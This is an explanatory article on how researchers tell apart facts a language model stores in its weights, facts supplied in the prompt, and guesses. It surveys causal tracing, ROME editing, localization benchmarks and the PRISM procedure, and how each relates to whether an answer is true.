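# How researchers separate where a language model stores a fact from whether the fact is true

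## Stored, supplied in the prompt, and true: three separate questions

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The trained model can answer factual questions, often correctly, although nobody entered a list of facts. Researchers want to know where each answer came from. Training may have stored the fact in the weights, or the prompt (the text that the user typed or pasted in) may have supplied it. Whether the answer is true is a separate question, since models store falsehoods, copy them from prompts, and sometimes give true answers by chance.

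A language model's answer alone doesn't show where the model got it. Vietnam, for example, cut its provincial-level units from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, around the change. If a model is asked how many provinces Vietnam has and answers "34", it may be recalling the reform from its training or using a news article in the prompt. If it answers "63", it may be recalling the old number, which was correct until the reform, or copying it from an outdated encyclopedia page. It could also have learned a number that was never right from an unreliable website. A model with no relevant information will often still give a number, which could happen to be 34.

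### Source crossed with world-status

Parametric memory is information a model can use because training stored it in the weights, or parameters, whether or not it is true. The context is the text in the prompt, which the model can read without having stored it. To separate the two, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, first ask a question with no supporting text, a closed-book test, and record the model's answer, even if it is as wrong as "Paris is the capital of Italy". They then write a conflict prompt, which contradicts the recorded answer with a statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" and then asks about Presley's citizenship. They count "Japan" as an answer from context and the earlier answer as one from memory.

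This scheme can mistake a guess for a stored fact. The weights take part in computing every answer, so an answer should count as coming "from the weights" only if training left information there about that particular fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Under the definition that Tighidet and colleagues use, all three answers would count as parametric knowledge. Tighidet and colleagues themselves observe that false closed-book answers tend to concern obscure subjects, where one would expect guessing. A closed-book answer is therefore evidence of memory, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have guessed.

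A claim's world-status is how it relates to the real world: true, false, outdated, true only in a fiction, or about something that does not exist. In *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. By that standard, a model is wrong if it presents a claim of any other status as a present fact. The finer labels are still useful because they point to different causes of error. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) match answers against dated records of who held which post, so they can tell a former office-holder's name from a name that fits no period. They warn that a name may have no match only because the records are incomplete.

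A meaningless phrase, such as "vegetative electron microscopy," can enter a model's weights by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced this one to a scanning error that ran together two columns of a 1950s journal, and to a probable mistranslation from Farsi decades later. When they gave snippets of the original papers to OpenAI's GPT-3, it consistently completed them with the phrase, but the older GPT-2 did not.

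Researchers also use unreal claims on purpose, but their terms for them are inconsistent. Here a fictional fact is a claim from published fiction, such as a novel's plot, that was probably in the model's training data. An invented fact is a claim made up for an experiment, so it cannot have been in that data. Papers call invented facts fictional, fictitious or synthetic. An invented fact is useful only while it stays out of the training data. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and colleagues posted sham papers online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. By April several chatbots were describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The article does not establish whether the chatbots got the claim from training or from a live web search, so it is unclear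 which column of the grid below their answers belong in.

| World-status | From the weights | From the context | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland, closed-book | "34" provinces, read from a recent article by a model trained before the reform | A little-known person's correct birthday, hit by chance |
| False | Knuckle-cracking may lead to arthritis (GPT-3, in Lin and colleagues) | "Japan" for Presley's citizenship, after the prompt asserts it | "1 January" for Kalai's birthday |
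| Outdated | "Wolf" as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (Llama-2, in Elbadry and colleagues) | "63" provinces, from an old encyclopedia page | A famous coach's name, offered blindly for a club that the coach left years ago |
| True only in a fiction | All artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics (GPT-3, in Lin and colleagues) | The murderer's name, from an unpublished story in the prompt | The right school house for a minor Harry Potter character, at one chance in four |
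| About something that does not exist | "Vegetative electron microscopy" as a laboratory method | Symptoms of bixonimania, repeated from a pasted sham paper | Symptoms improvised for a disease name that is new to the model |

The entries in the weights column are presumptions. "Wolf" looks like recall because Tom Wolf governed Pennsylvania before Josh Shapiro, but the model could have guessed the name. Some answers also belong in both columns, because a model may take one premise from the prompt and another from its weights.

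### Seen in training does not mean true

Whether a claim appears in the training text is a separate question from whether it is true. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, separate the two in a mathematical model. One random selection, together with a set of rules, determines which claims are true in a small artificial world. A second, independent selection determines which of those truths go into the training set, so a claim can be true but missing from it. They illustrate this with a family. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, whether or not any document mentions it.

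Xu and colleagues let only true claims into training, so the opposite case, a false claim seen in training, cannot arise in their model. The web has many such cases, including the microscopy phrase. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even a model fitted to error-free text will generate errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to answer at least a fifth of birthday questions incorrectly.

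Xu and colleagues also consider a simpler case in which the training set contains every true claim and nothing else. A detector of truth and a detector of familiarity would then agree on every claim, and no experiment could distinguish them. A careless test set creates the same problem. If the true items are textbook facts and the false ones are the same facts with the names scrambled, the training set probably contains all of the true sentences and few of the scrambled ones. A method that detects only familiarity will then appear to detect truth.

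### What a single accuracy score hides

Most factual benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Suppose a test offers four options per question, and a model recalls a share *r* of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*)/4, which is 0.7 when *r* is 0.6. Another model could also score 0.7 by recalling 70 percent of the answers and giving a stored falsehood on the remaining 30 percent. The score can't distinguish these two models, even though they store different information. This kind of scoring can even rank models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and colleagues, Model A admits when it is unsure, while Model B is similar but always guesses, and B scores higher.

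The same questions apply to errors. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which a post such as head of state or chief executive passed from one person to another. When asked who holds the post, with no date given, each of four models favoured the older name in 53 to 54 percent of cases. The researchers then added a date to the question and kept only the cases where the newer name became reasonably probable, as a sign that the model had stored it. Among those cases, the share in which the model switched from favouring the old name to favouring the new one once the date was added ranged from 4.1 percent in one model to 10.3 percent in another. The models therefore favoured outdated names at nearly the same rate, but the rate of demonstrable conflict between stored names was more than twice as high in some models as in others.

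Phan and Nguyen found the same pattern in the answers of deployed systems. Of 67 models, at least 20 contained information about the Vietnamese reform. Yet 14 of those 20 answered at most 11 percent of plain questions about old addresses with only the new province, and adding only a date to the questions raised that figure to as much as 100 percent. Judged by an ordinary score, most of those failures would have looked like missing information.

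It matters how many of a model's failures come from missing facts, because more training data would help with those, but it is doubtful that it would help a model recall facts it already stores. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) showed models the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer should come. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when asked ordinary questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

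### The parts of a model that the experiments use

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model processes these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small neural network, the feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. In an example from *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025), the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and "Paris" should get the highest probability.

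A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a text. It computes new ones for every text, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. A name earlier in the prompt can influence the answer only through attention. Many researchers suspect that the model stores facts in its MLP blocks. Causal tracing helps test this hypothesis by corrupting the model's input, then restoring single internal states to see which bring back the original answer.

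Training has two main phases. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across the whole body of text. Finetuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material, usually to make the model helpful in conversation, though experimenters also use it to store particular claims in the weights.

Researchers often compare the probabilities of several candidate answers instead of reading only the model's printed answer. This lets them detect shifts in probability that might not change the printed answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and compares the probability of London, the answer in the prompt, with that of Warsaw, the memorized answer. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), replacing a one-line falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability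 of the prompt's answer on all 31 models, by a median of 0.19.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually take the logarithm, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. Longer answers have lower sums, so Hossain and colleagues divide by the number of tokens. They treated the newer name as stored if this average passed a threshold of −3, or about 5 percent probability per token.

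A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where **h** is the activation vector, **w** and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Elbadry and colleagues trained such probes to predict whether a fact had changed since a model's training ended. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random changed fact above a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. On questions about all years, the probes reached 0.94 to 0.98. But most questions about changed facts mentioned recent years, so a probe could do well by detecting the year. When Elbadry and colleagues kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff, AUROC fell to 0.80 to 0.93. A probe can rely on any feature that separates its labelled examples,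 and even when it detects the intended property, this shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Knowledge, memory and belief

In philosophy, a person can normally know something only if it is true. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The simplest defines knowledge as a true belief that coheres with the believer's other beliefs, and another defines it as a justified true belief. Both exclude lucky guesses, either because a guess isn't a belief or because it isn't justified. Most experimental work uses a much looser test, which counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly.

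Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. If knowledge requires coherence, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its answers are inconsistent, but if knowledge requires justification, it does, because it could give a sound explanation when asked. Experts also disagree about whether models know things. In the accompanying survey, 54 percent of philosophers said that current models do not know anything and 11 percent said that they do, while 31 percent of computer scientists said no and 34 percent said yes.

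Parametric memory avoids this dispute because it does not have to be true or believed. A model's weights can hold both maps of Vietnam. They can also hold the Three Laws of Robotics as something Isaac Asimov wrote, without the model treating the laws as a description of real machines.

Belief is more than memory but less than knowledge. Truth is its standard of correctness, according to *Are language models rational?* (2024), so a false belief is defective but still a belief. For experiments, researchers need a criterion they can measure, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently gives answers in line with it when asked directly. This criterion is easy to test but probably too generous, since a model playing a role can also be consistent. Budding makes a related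 point about behaviour in general, which is that a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may be using the ears or the pupils, and its answers alone may not reveal which.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation that tracks truth accurately, is logically coherent, works the same way across subjects, and helps determine the model's output. They treat these criteria as matters of degree and leave open whether any model meets them. In what follows, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it, and represents it internally as it does the claims it treats as true. This definition borrows from both approaches. A false claim can meet all three conditions, which is what experimenters aim for when they implant one in a model.

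## Finding where in the weights a fact is stored

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and nothing in the prompt reveals the city, the model has either guessed or drawn on its weights. Localization researchers try to find which weights store the fact. Much of their work builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which traced facts through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The results are now of historical interest because GPT-2 XL is tiny beside current models, but researchers still use the paper's method, its test set and sometimes the same model.

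### Causal tracing

The method runs one prompt three times. In the clean run, the researchers save the model's activations, one vector for every token at every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer processes them. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt mentions, and the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", drops. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one corrupted vector with the clean vector saved from the same token and layer, then let the model compute the rest as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of which vectors carry such information.

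Two differences summarise the result, where *P* is the probability of the answer:

- total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)
- indirect effect of a state = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Restored at the last token of "Space Needle", layer 15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
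| Restored at the same token, layer 40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Restored at "in", layer 15 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The total effect is 0.70, and restoring the vector at layer 15 alone recovers half of it. The indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, because neighbouring layers may carry the same information. Restoring both layers then helps little more than restoring one.

Unlike a probe, tracing tests whether the model uses the information in its activations, because it changes them and measures the effect on the output.

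Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token had the strongest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its next word there. When they restored only the output of the MLP blocks at the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

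In a further test, they restored a clean vector but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers had affected the output through the MLP blocks above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect.

From this they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties of that subject. Attention in higher layers would then copy those properties to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact equally well. Later work found that some attention heads favour the memorised answer and others favour the one given in the prompt.

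### ROME, offered as confirmation

Tracing manipulates activations, so to test the hypothesis about weights, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. ROME treats that matrix, *W*, as a lookup table that takes a vector *k* representing the subject (the key) and returns a vector *Wk* representing the subject's properties (the value).

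To change a fact, they first compute the subject's key *k*\*, averaging over texts with 50 different random beginnings. They then search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. Finally they change the matrix:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which is *v*\*, so the subject's key now retrieves the new value. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that the block normally receives and keeps the interference with them small. The added term is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

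The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the model initially finds improbable. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the false answer more probable than the true one for 100 percent of edited prompts, after rounding, and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The edits were not supposed to change answers about similar subjects, and for these the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary finetuning of a single layer made the false answer more probable for 87.9 percent of paraphrases, but the true answer remained more probable in only 40.4 percent of cases involving similar subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before.

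"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. They carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. The paper takes this agreement as confirmation that the MLP blocks identified by tracing store the facts.

### Use, storage and editing

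This argument conflates three claims: that activations at a certain place matter when the model recalls the fact, that the weights at that place store the fact, and that editing those weights is the best way to change the fact. Any of these could be true without the others.

Tracing tests whether the model uses the vector at a given layer to recall a fact, but it gives only indirect evidence that the layer stores the fact, because each layer adds its output to a running total. The vector at layer 15 contains whatever layers 1 to 14 contributed, so restoring it restores their contributions too. Restoring only the MLP outputs narrows down the location, but those outputs still depend on what the MLPs received from earlier layers. The usual procedure also restores several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

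Testing whether a fact is easier to edit where tracing locates it requires editing at other layers too. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, yet editing still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero.

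Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from the failure at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. It never explained more than about 3 percent of additional variance. It did best on an artificial task that mimics tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

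Both sets of results can be right because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. On average, the early-to-middle MLP layers do well in both tracing and editing, but this agreement disappears for individual facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers add to the running total. On their reading, tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model computes, and editing shows where an intervention can change the output. Their result therefore leaves the claim about use intact but removes the confirmation from editing. If ROME works nearly as well where tracing finds nothing, its success at the traced layer is not evidence that the weights there held the original fact.

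Some edits fail for reasons unrelated to where the fact is stored. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits layer by layer and uses it to change China's continent to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL. The edit severely damaged the model's general ability to predict text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, fiftyfold. Other researchers had traced such collapses to subjects that consist of a single token at the start of the prompt. For these subjects, the denominator of Λ leaves its normal range, in this case by three orders of magnitude. Changing Germany's capital to Paris did no such damage because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt.

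### Tests where the experimenters know the answer

Researchers don't know where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle's city, so they can't directly check whether a localization method has found the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing the place themselves. Their INJ benchmark (for injection) uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training text is older than that. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the MLP weight vectors, spread over all layers, and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. Each of these vectors belongs to one neuron, a single unit inside an MLP block. They scored each localization method by the share of the chosen neurons it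 found.

The researchers tested five methods. They injected 1 percent of the vectors and let each method name 5 percent of the neurons in each layer, so choosing at random would find 5 percent of the injected vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, the best method was Hard Concrete, which found 76.4 percent. It comes from research on pruning, which removes the parts of a network that matter least. Integrated gradients, which earlier researchers had used to identify "knowledge neurons", found 27.2 percent. Scores varied a good deal between models, and even Hard Concrete found only 48.1 percent in GPT-2 XL.

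A good INJ score shows that a method can find weights that training has recently changed. Ordinary pretraining adjusts all the weights over a vast amount of text, and may not store a memory in so few of them. The companion benchmark, DEL (deletion), therefore uses text that models memorised during pretraining. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models, keeping those where the model, given 32 tokens of the original, could reproduce the next 48 almost word for word. They switched off the neurons that a method had identified, then measured how much of the passage the model still produced and how well it remembered the other passages. Switching neurons off is cruder than editing but more useful here, because editing can force a new output from almost anywhere in the model, while deletion should work only if the deleted neurons helped produce the passage.

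Switching off the 0.5 percent of Pythia-6.9B's neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7 percent of the target passage's tokens on average. It also damaged other memories, and every method had trouble erasing one passage without damaging others. Either the methods are imprecise or passages share neurons, and the DEL results don't show which. Both benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same ability. Causal tracing was not among the five, so the scores are not evidence that it works.

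A more recent experiment stores each subject's facts in a separate set of weights. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 150 films. Their base model, Qwen3.5-2B, had almost no knowledge of these films and answered none of the test questions correctly for 147 of them. The researchers froze the model and, for each film, trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that can be added to the model or removed. They trained each adapter on a list of facts about its film and eight questions with answers, and held back four more questions per film for the test.

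With an adapter and no facts in the prompt, accuracy on questions with a single right answer, such as who directed the film, rose from 0.7 to 25 percent. To check whether the adapters had merely taught the model to give short answers in the right format, the researchers swapped adapters among 30 films. A film's own adapter raised accuracy from 1.7 to 30 percent, another film's adapter left it at 1.7, and an adapter with random weights lowered it to zero. So the gain came from training on that film's own material. Pulici and colleagues caution that the base model's accuracy was so close to zero that the swap test could have missed a small general benefit. The main evidence is therefore the large gain from the right adapter.

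They also tried to pick a useful adapter by similarity. Films with similar facts tended to have similar adapter weights (a correlation of 0.329), but the adapter for the most similar other film did not help answer questions about the first, so similar weights can hold different facts. All these results concern facts that experimenters stored in isolation. They show that weights can hold a fact in a small, removable place, but not that pretraining stores facts this way.

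### How stable is the map?

If a fact is stored in one place, tracing should find it there however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" gave layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" gave layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" gave layer 20. Two wordings of a prompt about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples come from a tool demonstration, and the traces tended to fall in the same broad region of the model, but the differences make it doubtful that tracing can assign a fact to a single layer.

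The Space Needle prompts show how the effect of a prompt's wording can be mistaken for recall of a fact. Both prompts contained "in downtown", and "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely words at layer 3 or earlier, long before the layers that tracing identified. When the researchers rephrased the prompt to no longer end in "downtown", the early "Seattle" disappeared. The early prediction probably came from an association between "downtown" and the city's name, not from anything about the landmark.

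In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers takes this kind of fragility as an objection to the whole method, arguing that tracing and editing seem to pick out something narrower than a proposition. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still doesn't produce "Eiffel Tower", and the model appears to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Meng and colleagues had already reported that such edits work in only one direction, and concluded that the model stores the two directions separately. Chalmers also objects that the experimenter must choose each fact in advance and trace it individually, so tracing could never produce an open-ended list of what a model holds true.

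Restoring one component at a time may also miss components that seem unimportant alone but matter a great deal in combination. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of components in a small GPT-2 model and found that the joint effect was often larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Testing every combination is infeasible because the number of possible sets grows exponentially when the set size grows with the model, so they let each component be partly switched and used gradient descent to find a good set. Their clearest evidence of interaction comes from a test of gender bias, not factual recall, but single effects are added up the same way in both.

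Some recent evidence points to more precise locations. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for where models represent the subject of a fact, rather than the fact itself. They gave seven models varied prompts about each of 200 well-known people, places and other things ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump") and searched for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to the name. They scored each neuron by dividing the square of its average response by the response's variation across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the names.

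The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect the model's recall of facts. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripling its strength cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced names in questions with "X", gave the model an average vector for that position, and switched on a single neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on no neuron or the wrong one. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which probably inflates the result. The causal effects were weaker in the other models, and much less consistent outside the Qwen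 family.

These early neurons may be compatible with the middle layers that Meng and colleagues found in a different model. Yona and colleagues see the neurons as access points, which identify the subject so that circuits elsewhere can supply its properties. On that view, switching off the Obama neuron would block access to facts about Obama without erasing them. The result would then show that the model uses the neuron to recall those facts, but leave open where they are stored. Some names also share a neuron. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

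A map of where a model stores facts can also become outdated when finetuning changes the weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which components two models relied on during finetuning. The attention components shifted a lot, even on a task the model already did well before finetuning. The MLP components, which researchers associate with factual knowledge, stayed comparatively stable. Maps of facts should therefore stay accurate longer than maps of skills, but they are still worth rechecking after further training.

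### Would a false fact have a different map?

Tracing works the same way whether a model's answer is true or false. The experimenter picks an answer, normally the one the model gives, and measures its probability in three runs, none of which tests whether the answer is true. If a model outputs that knuckle-cracking may lead to arthritis, one can trace "arthritis" exactly as one traces "Seattle", and the result will show which activations support that output. In Chalmers's terms, tracing counts an activation as representing a claim because of its use, meaning its effect on later output, and ignores information, meaning whether the activation corresponds to anything upstream. Tracing also reveals little about whether the model is asserting the claim, since it might need the same activations to produce "Paris" when stating a fact as when continuing a story.

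Truths and falsehoods may still be stored in different places, but these experiments were not designed to test that. Hase and colleagues traced only facts that GPT-J got right, to ensure there was some knowledge to find, so they had no falsehoods for comparison. Chang and colleagues applied the same deletion test to all the passages they collected from GPT-2 XL, which include lists of American presidents and quotations from *Dune*. In Yona and colleagues' list, the neurons for Abraham Lincoln and the god Thor pass the suppression test, while those for George Washington and King Arthur fail it.

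ROME provides the best evidence that where a model stores a fact doesn't depend on whether the fact is true. Every edit in CounterFact writes a falsehood into the same kind of middle-layer block that tracing had linked to true facts, and the falsehood then generalises to paraphrases.

In one apparent exception, Benz and colleagues found that a falsehood inserted into GPT-2 XL emerged at an earlier layer than the truth it replaced. They read the model's intermediate vectors as if each were the final one, to see when an answer first emerges. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first hint of South Africa reached the ten most likely words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the most likely word by layer 24. But the two answers differ in how they got into the weights as well as in whether they are true. To separate these, researchers would have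 to use ROME to insert a true fact that the model lacked and see whether it also emerges early.

The same confound affects attempts to detect edits from the weights alone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify the edited layer. This is useful evidence about where a claim came from. But ROME's update has the same form when it corrects an error, so finding this form shows that the layer was edited, not that the claim is false. Work with the PRISM dataset found that traces also differ between facts a model recalls and answers it guesses, which is also a difference in source.

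For a fair comparison, researchers would trace true and false answers that a model learned in ordinary pretraining, from similar numbers of documents, and gives with similar confidence. Otherwise, a difference between the maps could reflect how familiar the answers are rather than whether they are true.

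## Telling recall from guessing and from missing knowledge

Researchers who localize facts have mostly traced correct answers, assuming the model recalled them. But a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may answer "Sweden" because it stored her country of birth during training, or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) to argue that accuracy alone cannot identify recall.

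Another cue is word overlap between question and answer, as when a model completes "Mexico City is the capital of" by copying the first word. A sentence template may also favour one answer whoever the subject is. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in training text. Saynova and colleagues call such shortcuts heuristics, which draw on a general association rather than on anything stored about the subject. Where no cue helps, the model may still be right by chance.

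### The PRISM recipe

Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a procedure for collecting separate sets of prompts for recall, heuristics, guesses and ordinary text. Models differ in what they have stored, so each model needs its own sets. The researchers built sets for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, which are all old models now.

The procedure first checks that the model is completing a fact. The next word must be of the right type, so "the" is not a valid answer to a prompt about a birthplace. The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased templates, and cover seven relations, such as place of birth and citizenship.

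It then tests confidence by rewording the prompt. For each wording, the researchers take the model's three most likely next words. An answer counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if this happens for only one. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and expected small changes to make little difference. But the five-wording threshold is stricter for relations with fewer wordings. Place of birth has only five, so a confident answer must be in the top three for all of them, while country of origin has sixteen.

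Three filters test for heuristics. The overlap filter checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name. The name filter prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common, and checks whether the model's ten most likely replies include the answer. The template filter replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checks whether the answer is still among the ten most likely replies.

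Because the filters can miss cues, PRISM also controls whether the model could have stored the fact. For the heuristic set, the researchers used made-up names such as "Serok Nuvrome", which they checked against the database Wikidata. The model cannot have stored the citizenship of someone who does not exist, so a confident answer must come from a cue. For the recall set, they used real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had an average view rate above 1,000 in 2019. The model's answer also had to be correct and confident, with no heuristic detected.

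| Set | Main selection rules | Example from GPT-2 XL | Strongest effect in causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | End of the prompt, late layers |
| Guess | Real subject with few page views, answer in the top three for one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (correct: Philadelphia) | End of the prompt, late layers |
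| Heuristic | Made-up subject, at least five wordings, one filter triggered | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | No clear peak |
| Exact recall | Real subject with many page views, at least five wordings, correct, no filter triggered | "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" → "Japan" | Subject's last token, middle MLP layers |

For GPT-2 XL, the rules for exact recall left 1,322 prompts, which cover only 191 different facts.

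### Tracing gives different maps for recall and guessing

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 GPT-2 XL prompts from each set. Only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle MLP layers that Meng and colleagues had reported. The two Llama models gave similar results. These results support the hypothesis that those layers help recall facts, but they also mean it does not describe every plausible answer to a factual question.

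Averaging over prompts can hide the differences among recall, heuristics and guesses. When the researchers mixed the three in roughly equal parts, the familiar peak returned, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets that did not show it on their own. They suggest that recalled answers dominate such averages because the model assigns them higher probability.

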